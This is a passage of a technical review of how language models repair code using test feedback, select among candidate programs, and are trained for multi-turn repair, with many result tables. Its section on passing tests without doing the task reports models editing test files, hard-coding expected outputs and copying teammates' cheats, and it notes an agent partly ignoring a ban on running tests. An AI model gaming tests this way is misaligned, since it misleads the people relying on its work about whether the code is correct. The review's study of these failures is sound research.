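| New program, advice for this failure | 85.3% |
| New program, advice for a different failure | 86.1% |
| New program, the same advice every time | 86.1% |
| Edited program, advice for this failure | 21.4% |

The advice helped a great deal, and it beat resampling by about 15 points even when both methods had the same number of tokens. But it didn't have to match the failure to help, so most of its value was as general guidance on the task. Aphale and Singh therefore also put it in the first prompt. On 700 new scenes, this raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%. After six attempts, success was 92.4%, compared with 89.6% when the advice came only after a failure, a difference within the noise.

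General advice can also be wrong for a particular task. One task required the robot to pick up a nut by its rim, and the advice to grasp at the centre lowered recovery from 97.5% to 82.5%. The very low score for editing fits Verma's account of anchoring, but the editing prompt also gave different instructions, so the old program may not be the only cause.

### Letting the test results decide

A system can also mix repairs with new programs and decide after each attempt which to try next. *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares this to playing several slot machines with unknown odds. A gambler has to divide their money between the machine that looks best and others that might be better. In the paper's method, REx, every program is a machine, and playing it means asking the model for a repair. One machine is a blank program,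 and "repairing" it means writing a new one.

REx doesn't know how likely a repair of a given program is to succeed, so it represents that chance with a probability distribution,

$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}\big(1+Ch,\; 1+C(1-h)+N\big),$$

where $h$ is the share of tests the program passes, $N$ is the number of failed repairs of it so far, and $C$ controls how much the test results count. The search then works as follows:

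1. Draw a random value of $\theta$ for every program, including the blank one.
2. Repair the program with the highest value.
3. Stop if the new program passes every test. Otherwise, add it to the list, add 1 to $N$ for the program that the model just repaired, and go back to step 1.

The average value of $\theta$ is $(1+Ch)/(2+C+N)$. With $C=10$, a program that passes 80% of its tests starts at 0.75 and falls to 0.50 after six failed repairs. A program that passes 40% starts at 0.42, so REx picks it much more often after those six failures than before them. The blank program has no test results, so its average is $1/(2+N)$, which starts at 0.50 and falls to 0.17 after four failed drafts. REx uses these averages only to compare programs, and they are much too high to be realistic success rates.

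Tang and colleagues compared REx with simpler rules, such as always repairing the program that passes the most tests, and counted model calls rather than tokens. On competition-level APPS problems, REx matched the best competing method with about half as many calls. On a set of software verification problems, it needed between a fifth and a half as many, but it did not reduce the number of calls on introductory APPS problems. When many calls were allowed, REx usually solved only modestly more problems than the other rules.

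Pass rates are also a rough guide to how close a program is to working, because a program with one small bug can pass the same share of tests as a program with the wrong algorithm. Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Make Every Expansion Count*, therefore trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to choose repairs from their descriptions. The main model first describes several possible edits to each failed program. The small model uses the test output, the diagnosis and each proposed edit to predict how many steps that edit is from a working program. The main model then carries out only the most promising edit.

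CodeTriage, which reads feedback to choose the next edit, needed 11.5 revisions on average to find a fix on problems from the same kind of data as its training. The best earlier method needed 14.6, and choosing at random needed 16.5. These averages cover only searches where a fix existed. When eleven other models wrote the repairs, CodeTriage solved 84.8% of problems within 16 revisions, and REx, a ten-line rule, solved 83.8%. Reading the feedback therefore improves the choice, but the improvement over REx was small on unfamiliar models. CodeTriage also can't start again, because it chooses only among edits to an existing program.

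### When repeated repair stops paying

A simpler policy is to repair a program a fixed number of times and then start again. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, tried to work out the best moment for this from how quickly repairs lose their effect. They gave 18 models up to six attempts at each HumanEval problem and fitted the curve

$$E(t) = E_0e^{-\lambda t},$$

where $E(t)$ is the effectiveness of attempt $t$, $E_0$ is the share of problems solved at the first attempt, and $\lambda$ is the rate of decline. For Llama 3.1 8B, $\lambda$ was 1.11, so each attempt was about a third as effective as the one before. For Codestral 22B it was 0.34, and each attempt kept about 71% of the previous one's effect. The curve fitted most models well, but not all of them.

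A decline like this can happen even if the model isn't getting worse at repair, because the easy problems tend to be solved first and the remaining ones are harder. In the earlier example, with equal numbers of easy and hard problems, new programs would solve 30% of the remaining problems at the first attempt, then 21%, 14% and 10%, although the model stays the same. Verma found that the returns from resampling also fell quickly after the first two retries.

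A restart is a better test because it changes the method while the problems stay the same. Adnan and Kuhn cleared the conversation when the curve predicted that effectiveness would have fallen by 50% or 80%, and kept the total at six attempts. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by five of the nine models they tested this way.

| Model | No restart | Restart at 50% loss | Restart at 80% loss |
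|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct | 54.3 | 62.8 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1 | 92.1 | 90.2 |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0 | 88.4 | 91.5 |
| Devstral 24B | 94.5 | 93.9 | 95.1 |

Across all nine models, the average rose from 81.2% to 85.2% with the earlier restart and to 84.7% with the later one. Codestral and Devstral each solved one fewer problem with the early restart. Restarts also reduced token use in some cases. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, for example, used about 89,000 tokens instead of 108,000.

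The exact timing matters less than these formulas suggest. Adnan and Kuhn chose the restart points using the same problems they tested them on, and the two restart points gave similar averages. They also didn't test six independent programs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the earlier restart came after one repair, and Arimbur's results for that model suggest that skipping repair might have worked about as well.

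*Escalate on Failure* (2026) tested a restart at a more natural point, when a model that had failed in its fast mode switched to slower reasoning. Two runs that cleared the conversation at the switch solved 222 and 219 exercises, while three runs that kept the failed attempts solved between 215 and 217. Clearing the conversation probably helps only modestly, but it also leaves the model less to read. The choice is harder for an agent that has been editing a whole repository, because starting again can discard a lot of correct work.

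## How much does execution help when no reliable tests are given?

The loop of running and revising a program stops once the program passes its visible tests, so it can't fix a mistake that those tests miss. Suppose the task is to write `second_largest(nums)`, which returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, and the model writes:

```python
def second_largest(nums):
    return sorted(nums)[-2]
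```

If the only visible test is `second_largest([3, 1, 2]) == 2`, the program passes and the loop stops. But for `[5, 5, 4]` it returns 5 instead of 4, because it counts the 5 twice. If 60 of 100 first drafts are right, 25 are wrong but pass the visible tests like this one, and 15 fail the visible tests, the model would solve only 75 problems even if it repaired all 15 failing drafts.

An agent that fixes bugs in a real project often has even less to test its fix against. The project's existing tests may not cover the bug, so the agent has to write its own checks.

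### Banning agents from running code

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, measured how much execution helps when no reliable tests are given. They used SWE-bench, a benchmark that takes real bug reports from public software projects and runs hidden tests to check whether an agent's patch resolves the issue.

They first analysed 7,745 public records of earlier attempts, covering four agent systems and twelve models. The agents ran tests 8.8 times per issue on average, ranging from 2.0 times for one combination of agent and model to 18.7 for two others. Tests passed more often towards the end of an attempt. That would happen whether the agent had used the tests to find a fix or only to confirm one it had already found.

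To find out which, Lin and colleagues ran 3,000 new attempts. Three agents each tried 200 issues, the first 100 from each of two versions of the benchmark, under five levels of access to execution. At the strictest level, the prompt told the agent not to run tests, and the project's dependencies were missing. The agent could run tests once at the second level and three times at the third. At the fourth, it could run anything but had to consider the cost, and at the fifth it had no restrictions. Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex used GPT-5.2, and OpenCode used the much weaker Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The table gives the percentage of issues resolved.

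| Agent and version | Banned | One run | Three runs | Cost warning | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

For the two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, banning execution lowered the score by an average of 1.25 points, which is not statistically significant. Out of 400 pairs of attempts, 21 succeeded only with execution and 16 only without it. Execution may still make a difference, because Lin and colleagues could rule out a gap of more than five points in only one of the six rows, Codex on Verified.

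Claude Code didn't fully obey the ban on running tests. It launched about 0.8 test runs per issue, and roughly half of them gave a usable result. When the researchers blocked the test commands outright on Verified, it resolved 63% of issues, four percentage points less than with no restrictions.

The budget columns are harder to interpret because nothing enforced the budgets. With a budget of one run, Claude Code launched more than six runs per issue and OpenCode launched 11 to 13. OpenCode got its best scores with this budget, and Lin and colleagues attribute them to a single well-chosen run. But OpenCode ran tests about as often as with no limit, so the number of runs can't explain the improvement.

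Banning execution cut Claude Code's token use by 56% to 62% and its running time by about half. Codex's token use fell by only 1% to 14%, because most of what it read and wrote had nothing to do with test output. Without execution, developers also don't have to build and maintain a working environment for every project.

The commercial agents seem to have gained little from execution because they could usually find the bug by reading. On issues they resolved both with and without execution, they edited a correct file more than 95% of the time either way. More than half of their attempts involved a single edit.

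The agents' own tests also missed many of the remaining mistakes. Lin and colleagues looked at issues that an agent failed under both conditions and on which it ran tests after editing the code. At least one of these test runs passed in 81% of cases for Claude Code and in all cases for Codex. The percentages are approximate because the paper's counts of these failures are inconsistent. One passing run also doesn't mean that the final patch passed everything the agent tried. Still, a pass was clearly poor evidence of a correct fix. OpenCode, by contrast, ran tests after editing in only about half of its failures, and only 11% of those included a pass.

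These results may not apply to bugs that are hard to understand from the code and the report alone. Lin and colleagues mention slow programs and certain security flaws as cases where running the code may matter more. Newer models, which may write better tests, have also replaced both commercial models.

The models may also have memorised the fixes, since the issues and their fixes are public. Only 24% of Claude Code's patches and 1% of Codex's were identical with and without execution, which makes word-for-word recall unlikely, but a model could still remember roughly where a bug was. Lin and colleagues point out that OpenCode's model finished training before Verified was released. However, Verified is a selection from an older benchmark, so the model may still have seen the fixes.

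### What changes when the tests are right

Execution helped far more when an agent could use the benchmark's own tests. Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, tried this with the coding agent Aider. After Aider wrote a program, the researchers ran the ground-truth tests and let it revise the program up to three times. Some tasks came as a single request, and others as three successive requests that built up to the same program. The table gives the percentage of final programs that were both correct and secure.

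| Model and task format | No feedback | One retry | Up to three retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, single request | 67.2 | 94.7 | 98.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, single request | 63.4 | 93.8 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, single request | 54.2 | 92.2 | 96.0 |
| GPT-4o, single request | 55.9 | 78.2 | 84.3 |
| o3, three requests | 37.8 | 78.1 | 92.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three requests | 32.6 | 72.8 | 93.9 |
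| Gemini 2.5 Flash, three requests | 19.5 | 76.4 | 88.1 |
| GPT-4o, three requests | 26.9 | 45.9 | 60.2 |

One retry raised the single-request scores by 22 to 38 points, and three of the four models scored above 90%. But the feedback seems to have come from the same tests that decided the score, so part of the gain may come from fitting the programs to those tests. Rawal and colleagues call the study preliminary, and they didn't compare the retries with new programs written from scratch. The tasks are also quite different from SWE-bench issues, so better tests can't explain the whole difference from Lin and colleagues' results.

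### When the model writes the tests

A model without tests can write its own, but it must work out the right output for each input. Suppose it has written a correct version of `second_largest`, which removes duplicates before sorting. If it then writes the incorrect test `second_largest([5, 5, 4]) == 5`, the correct program fails. The feedback gives the exact input, the expected value and the actual value, and a model that follows it will put the bug back in.

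In *TDD-Agent* (2026), the agent writes tests first, and after a failure it may revise the program, the tests or both. If everything passes, the prompt suggests adding stronger tests. This lets the agent fix a wrong test, but it could also drop a correct test that its program can't pass.

Another approach is to stop treating any single test as reliable and look for agreement. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, introduced the best-known version:

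1. Sample many programs and, separately, many tests from the same model.
2. Run every program on every test.
3. Group the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
4. Multiply the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass, and return a program from the group with the highest score.

In CodeT's example, the task is to square a number. Two programs pass the same three tests, so their group scores 2 × 3 = 6. A third program passes four tests, but no other program passes the same four, so it scores 1 × 4 = 4. CodeT picks one of the first two, even though the third passes more tests.

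With 100 programs per problem from an OpenAI Codex model, CodeT raised pass@1 on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8%. The 47.0% baseline is the average accuracy of a single program, while CodeT uses all 100 programs plus the tests. A more useful baseline runs the same 100 programs on the generated inputs, ignores the expected outputs, and picks from the largest group of programs that behave alike. It scored 55.1%, so the expected outputs added about 11 points, even though some were wrong. On the much harder CodeContests problems, CodeT raised pass@1 only from 0.7% to 2.1%.

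CodeT assumes that wrong programs rarely agree, but this assumption can fail because the same model writes both the programs and the tests. If the model usually overlooks the word "distinct" in the `second_largest` task, most of its programs will return 5 for `[5, 5, 4]` and most of its tests will expect 5, so CodeT will select a wrong program. As with self-consistency, agreement helps only when the errors differ from one another.

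CodeT can also require many generated tests. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026), which used CodeT as a baseline, allowed it up to 500 tests per problem on an extended version of HumanEval. The limit was 100 on LiveCodeBench, where problems are longer and generating tests took more compute. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) also checks agreement between tests and candidate programs, but uses it to discard invalid tests rather than to choose a program.

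### Inputs that tell two programs apart

Finding a useful test input is often easier than predicting its correct output. S* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to choose among candidate programs. It runs all the programs on some generated inputs and groups those with the same outputs. For each pair of groups, a model reads one program from each and writes an input on which they should differ. The system runs both programs on that input, and the model chooses the better one based on the actual outputs. The final answer comes from the group with the most wins.

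The input `[3, 1, 2]` doesn't distinguish the two versions of `second_largest`, because both return 2. On `[5, 5, 4]`, one returns 5 and the other returns 4. The model can still choose wrongly, but it only has to decide which output fits the task instead of judging two whole programs.

The full system starts with 16 programs, repairs each one up to twice using the visible tests, and then selects one. On LiveCodeBench, it raised GPT-4o mini's score from 40.9% to 61.3%. A vote over 16 unrepaired programs scored 46.6%, and repairing a single program scored 51.7%. Both baselines used much less computation, since the full system may write 48 programs before selection.

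A separate test compared ways of selecting from the same pool of eight repaired programs, averaged over four models. Picking at random among the programs that passed the visible tests scored 53.8%, and the new method scored 57.5%. Model-written tests seem to have helped a little, since their four individual scores average 55.3%, and separating inputs helped about two points more. Li and colleagues report that model-written tests brought no improvement, because their expected outputs were often wrong, but the printed average of 53.1% for those tests doesn't match the four individual scores.

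The method depends on visible tests, as *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found by removing them. The paper compares the method with its own system, DiffCodeGen, which selects a program without using a model. It uses a fuzzer, a program that repeatedly generates inputs to find ones that make the code take new paths. DiffCodeGen then runs all the candidates on those inputs, divides them into two clusters by behaviour, and returns the most typical program from the larger cluster. Each method chose from 18 programs, and the table gives the percentage of LiveCodeBench problems solved.

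| Method, no visible tests | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 14B | 32B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single program | 29.4 | 44.8 | 47.4 | 40.9 |
| Vote using model-written tests | 37.5 | 50.8 | 45.5 | 46.6 |
| Li and colleagues' selector | 35.6 | 46.1 | 44.2 | 47.7 |
| DiffCodeGen | 38.9 | 47.9 | 54.0 | 54.4 |

Without visible tests, the selector did worse than the vote on all three of these Qwen models, and with the 32B model it did worse than a single program. DiffCodeGen did best on three of the four models shown, although He and colleagues ran this comparison only once. It also used far fewer input tokens. With the 7B model it used 1.1 million, compared with 6.9 million for the vote and 27.2 million for the selector.

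### Passing the test without doing the task

Incorrect programs can pass tests by accident, but a model may also deliberately write code to pass a test that is wrong. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by changing the tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the task. For `second_largest`, the altered test might require `[3, 1, 2]` to give 3 instead of 2. No correct program can pass such a test, so a model whose code passes must have violated the specification.

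Models had instructions to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. GPT-5 still passed 76% of SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of tasks with one wrong value on LiveCodeBench, where the problems are shorter. Some models edited the test file. Others wrote code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected value, or returned an object that counted as equal to any text. A few cases may have been misunderstandings, because a model can take an odd test in a large project as a sign of what the developers want.

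Feedback makes cheating more common. Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions raised the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the cheating rate on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. These changes don't cancel out, because the cheating rate applies only when a test is wrong. Still, a program that passes after many failures is more suspect than one that passes on the first try.

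Zhong and colleagues also tested several remedies. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but models then solved fewer of the original tasks. Making tests read-only stopped models from editing them but not from writing code for specific inputs. On LiveCodeBench, the strictest prompt instructions cut GPT-5's cheating on contradictory tests from 92% to 1%. Giving models a phrase that would end the task and call for a human cut GPT-5's cheating rate on SWE-bench from 54% to 9% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

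Cheating can also spread between agents that share their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave *ImpossibleBench* problems to 20,111 agents in 17 experiments, mostly with GPT-5.6 Luna. When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs, which the software labelled "accepted" if they passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

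The problems in one of those two groups may have been easier to cheat on, so a later experiment that planted the cheats is better evidence. In it, 44% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated when the record contained no cheat, and 96% did when it contained one accepted cheat. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Luna's starting rate was much higher than 7%, probably because the team instructions stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, that sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

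The spread of cheating between agents resembles conformity in debate, but a teammate's cheat also gives an agent code that passes a test no honest program can pass. That may be why rejecting cheats only partly stopped the spread. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated.

Warnings worked better if they came early. When the record had no labels, a chat message from an honest agent naming the faulty test cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. Once the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning. Vaid recommends accepting a program only after it passes hidden tests, but did not test this. Vaid also did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop other agents from copying them.

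## Can models be trained to use feedback and other answers better?

Researchers can prompt a model to revise its answer, but a model trained to answer only once has had little practice revising. They often improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt with a number called a reward, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. If every attempt ends after one answer, this training doesn't teach the model what to do after a mistake.

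This kind of training can even make a model worse at revising. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on maths problems with one answer per attempt, then told it to try again whenever it was wrong. On about 70% of the problems it never solved, it gave the same wrong answer five times. Training concentrates probability on the answers the model gives most often, which makes repetition more likely. For example, if the chance of a particular answer rises from 50% to 90%, the chance that two independent attempts both give it rises from 25% to 81%.

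When they trained the model over several turns instead, with "try again" as the only feedback, its success rate over five attempts rose by up to 14%. But Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, found no such benefit with the same model on GSM8K: after eight turns, models trained on one turn and on several scored about the same. The multi-turn model did worse when it had to write eight separate answers. But they set the temperature to 0, which should make those answers nearly identical, so this test mostly measured the first answer. The multi-turn model seems to have started less accurate and caught up over the turns. Rewarding it for using fewer turns reduced this initial disadvantage.

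Execution feedback gives models more to learn from than "try again" does.

### Which attempt deserves the credit?

Training over several turns raises the problem of credit assignment. A failed first draft may deserve some credit if the feedback on it led to a correct repair. Suppose a model writes two drafts, A and B, then two repairs of each, and the reward is the share of tests passed. The last two columns show two ways to credit the drafts for their repairs.

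| Draft | Its own reward | Rewards of its repairs | Credit from the best result | Credit from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 1.0 and 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Draft A earned a higher reward than draft B, but only B led to a working program. The first rule scores a draft by the highest reward that it or any of its repairs earned, so B scores higher. The second rule averages the draft's own reward with the mean reward of its repairs. A still scores higher under this rule because B's second repair was poor.

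Both rules come from *MURPHY* (2025), which builds on a common training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO compares each program with others written for the same prompt:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}.$$

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely. A's advantage is +1 and B's is −1 when advantages are calculated from the drafts' own rewards. The signs reverse when the drafts get credit from the best result.

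That rule may weaken the incentive to get the program right the first time, because a faulty draft with one successful repair gets the same credit of 1.0 as a draft that works immediately.

### RLEF: one reward at the end

*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler rule. The model writes up to three programs and sees the results of the visible tests after each failure. At the end, it receives a reward of 1 if its last program passes all the visible and hidden tests, and −1 otherwise. Responses without valid code also receive a small penalty. The hidden tests matter because a model could pass the visible ones by copying the expected outputs from the feedback.

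In the example above, the path from B to its first repair would earn 1 and the other three paths −1. The method, reinforcement learning from execution feedback, trains a second network to predict the final reward from the conversation so far. Each response gets credit for how far the outcome exceeds that prediction, without the method trying to work out how much each draft contributed. This is a form of proximal policy optimization (PPO).

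Gehring and colleagues trained two Llama 3.1 models on about 12,700 problems from CodeContests. The table shows the percentage of test problems each method solved when it could write three programs and submit one.

| Model and training | Separate programs | Turns with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, no further training | 11.6 | 10.5 |
| 8B, trained on single turns | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| 8B, RLEF | 9.5 | 16.0 |
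| 70B, no further training | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| 70B, trained on single turns | 27.3 | 32.9 |
| 70B, RLEF | 30.3 | 40.1 |

When all the models used feedback, RLEF beat single-turn training by 5.1 points with the 8B model and 7.2 with the 70B model. After RLEF, repair clearly beat resampling, which it rarely did with prompts alone. The 8B model got no better at writing separate programs, so its whole gain came from the later turns.

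The trained models used the content of the feedback. When Gehring and colleagues replaced the feedback with test results from an unrelated problem, the models repaired far fewer programs. Training also reduced the anchoring seen in prompted repair. The original models often returned the same program despite the error message, while the trained ones made larger changes.

RLEF's lead over the original model shrinks with more samples, falling from 12.6 points to 4.2 when the 70B model could write 100 programs and submit ten. Gehring and colleagues attribute this to less varied output after training. With the same total number of programs, the trained models still did better when they wrote them in chains of three or five turns than when they wrote each one separately. Chains of ten turns brought no further benefit.

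### µCode: copying the best program

Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, argue that code generation doesn't need credit assignment at all. Whether a program is correct depends only on the task, so a model can always write a correct one on its next turn, whatever it wrote before. Their method, µCode, therefore trains the model to imitate good programs:

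1. Let the model attempt each problem over several turns, and record which programs are correct.
2. Train a verifier to give correct programs higher scores than incorrect ones.
3. For each problem, pick the program with the highest score.
4. Train the model to write that program from every point in the recorded attempts, then repeat from step 1.

The argument holds for an ideal programmer, who wouldn't need feedback. But a real model is more likely to repair some failed drafts correctly than others.

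Jain and colleagues trained Llama models on only 374 MBPP problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. In the last two columns, the model writes five programs in each turn, and the visible tests and a verifier are used to choose one.

| Model and test | Single-turn training, one turn | Untrained, three turns | µCode, three turns | Untrained, five per turn | µCode, five per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
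| 1B, MBPP | 35.7 | 38.9 | 37.9 | 48.5 | 50.7 |
| 1B, HumanEval | 34.1 | 29.3 | 35.4 | 34.3 | 41.7 |
| 8B, MBPP | 53.7 | 58.9 | 62.3 | 68.1 | 68.8 |
| 8B, HumanEval | 54.9 | 60.4 | 57.9 | 61.2 | 62.2 |

µCode beat single-turn training in every row, by 1.3 to 8.6 points, but it also had three turns instead of one. Compared with an untrained model that had three turns, it gained in two rows and lost in two. With five programs per turn, the 8B model's lead over the untrained model was a point or less. Most of the improvement in those columns came from choosing among more programs, so for the 8B model µCode's training added little.

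### ReVeal: learning to write tests as well

RLEF and µCode both need visible tests, but *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write its own. After each program, the model writes tests, the system runs them, and the model sees the results in the next turn. The model earns rewards for the share of reference tests its final program passes, for how much each repair raises that share, and for writing tests that a known correct solution passes.

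Rewarding tests directly could teach the model to write trivial programs that are easy to test. Jin and colleagues therefore give the code no credit for good tests, but give the tests credit if the next program improves. During training, the share of correct tests rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. This addresses a major weakness of prompted systems, which often write incorrect tests.

The main experiment started from DAPO-Qwen-32B, a model already trained on maths, and tested the resulting models on LiveCodeBench. Single-turn training reached 36.5%. ReVeal scored almost the same after one turn (36.9%), but reached 39.5% after three turns and 42.4% after up to 19, although it was trained with at most three. With a different starting model, ReVeal scored 38.0% over six turns and single-turn training scored 33.9%. The rewards for individual turns contributed only 0.5 points of that 4.1-point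 gain.

ReVeal also kept its lead in pass@k for up to 128 samples, but each of its samples could contain six programs and several test runs, while each sample from the single-turn model contained one program. So it is unclear how much of the lead would remain if both methods could write the same number of programs.

### MURPHY: passing credit back

*MURPHY* uses the best-result rule from the earlier example. For each training problem, the model writes eight drafts and up to eight repairs of each failed draft. The main baseline is GRPO-MT, which also trains over several turns but gives every attempt in a chain the reward of the last one. The main comparisons don't include a baseline trained on single turns.

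The table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench problems solved by Qwen3-4B with up to one, three or five attempts.

| Difficulty and attempts | Original model | GRPO-MT | µCode | ReVeal | MURPHY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, 1 | 45.3 | 47.9 | 52.8 | 46.5 | 51.1 |
| Medium, 3 | 58.4 | 59.5 | 61.2 | 62.4 | 66.2 |
| Medium, 5 | 61.7 | 60.6 | 63.2 | 61.6 | 67.6 |
| Hard, 1 | 10.8 | 11.1 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 14.3 |
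| Hard, 3 | 16.2 | 18.3 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 21.3 |
| Hard, 5 | 19.2 | 19.1 | 20.1 | 19.1 | 24.3 |

MURPHY's lead over the other trained models holds at three and five attempts, which suggests that credit assignment matters. But much of its gain over the original model comes from better first attempts. On medium problems, it led the original model by 5.8 points after one attempt and 5.9 after five. Over the later attempts, the original model solved 30% of the problems it had first failed, and MURPHY solved 34%. On hard problems the figures were 9% and 12%, so the training improved repair only slightly on both sets. For Qwen3-1.7B on MBPP, however, the lead grew from 1.3 points after one attempt to 8.1 after three.

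The best-result rule, which credits failed drafts, didn't make first attempts worse than crediting the average did. With OLMo-2-7B, it raised the HumanEval score after three attempts from 41.9% to 52.2%, and also raised the first-attempt score. With Qwen3-1.7B, the two rules differed by about a point. Training Qwen3-1.7B on three turns instead of two brought no clear benefit.

The number of programs can multiply with every turn, so training takes a lot of compute. Training Qwen3-4B took about 11 hours on eight H100 processors with MURPHY and 23 hours with ReVeal. Discarding the less informative groups of repairs before updating the model shortened each of MURPHY's training steps by 21% and lowered accuracy by less than a point. *MURPHY* doesn't compare repair with generating the same number of independent programs, so it's unclear from its results whether repair is the better use of those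 attempts.

### Predicting what a program will do

Sometimes a system can't run code, for example because a dependency is missing. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict a program's output by reasoning through the code. The training data included about 80 million step-by-step descriptions of real program runs. The models then practised predicting outputs and received a reward for each correct prediction.

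For the repair loop, Maimon and colleagues used CWM, an open model from Meta. The model writes a program, predicts its output for each visible test, compares the prediction with the expected output, and decides whether to submit the program or revise it. It received real test results during training and used its predictions in their place only at test time. The table gives the percentage of competition problems that the final program solved.

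| Method | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original CWM | 49.0 | 57.4 |
| Further training, one program | 60.8 | 61.0 |
| Repair with predicted outputs | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Repair with real outputs | 65.3 | 63.8 |

Repair with predicted outputs recovered about half of what real execution added to ordinary training. Those gains were only 2.4 and 1.3 points, and the model wrote more than one program to achieve them. On CodeContests, its first drafts were right 57.8% of the time, compared with 60.8% after ordinary training, so repair had to make up that difference before it produced any net gain. Maimon and colleagues also found that using the predictions to choose among ten programs worked better than using them for repair.

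Without the new training, prompting models to use the same loop lowered their scores. The original CWM lost 4.8 points on CodeContests and 7.4 on LiveCodeBench, while Qwen3-32B lost 10.6 and 20.1. These models often predicted the wrong output or ignored the feedback. Even trained models struggle with long calculations, such as multiplying large numbers, and they still need visible tests with known answers.

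### Rewarding aggregators for finding a minority answer

Training can also help an aggregator, which has to recognise when most of the candidate answers are wrong. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B to read eight solutions to a maths problem and write a final one. Their method, AggLM, gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise.

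The choice of training examples matters. If the majority answer is usually right, an aggregator can get most of the reward by copying it. If the majority is always wrong, rewards are rare and the aggregator is never trained to accept a correct majority answer. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues used all the examples with a wrong majority and half as many with a right one. The aggregator trained on this mixture scored 70.7% on the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 64.2% when trained only on the wrong-majority examples and 66.2% when trained on all the examples.

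The table gives average accuracy in per cent with eight solutions per problem.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 50.9 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| Majority vote | 67.9 | 45.9 | 29.0 | 26.7 |
| Prompted aggregator | 63.6 | 44.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| AggLM | 70.7 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.1 |

AggLM beat voting by 2.8 to 5.4 points, while the same model without training did no better than voting on average. AggLM's advantage was largest when the solutions disagreed most. It also beat voting by 0.8 to 8.4 points when the solutions came from the stronger Qwen3-8B.

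The merge generated about a third as many tokens as one solution, because the aggregator reads only the finished solutions, not the thinking behind them. On three of the four tests, AggLM with eight solutions also beat a vote over sixteen, which needed nearly twice as many generated tokens. This is good evidence that, for a given number of tokens, a trained aggregator can improve accuracy more than extra votes can. However, the comparison doesn't include a vote over answers from a solver trained further on the same problems as the aggregator. That training raised the solver's own accuracy on HMMT 2024 from 22.5% to 27.2%, so such a vote might have closed part of the gap.

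AggLM can sometimes solve a problem even when every candidate solution is wrong. In one published example, it reached the correct answer, 510, when the candidates' answers included 15, 28 and 508. But the reward depends only on the final answer, so training doesn't guarantee that an aggregator follows the reasoning it reads, as Wu and colleagues' test with swapped answers showed.

### Training agents to debate

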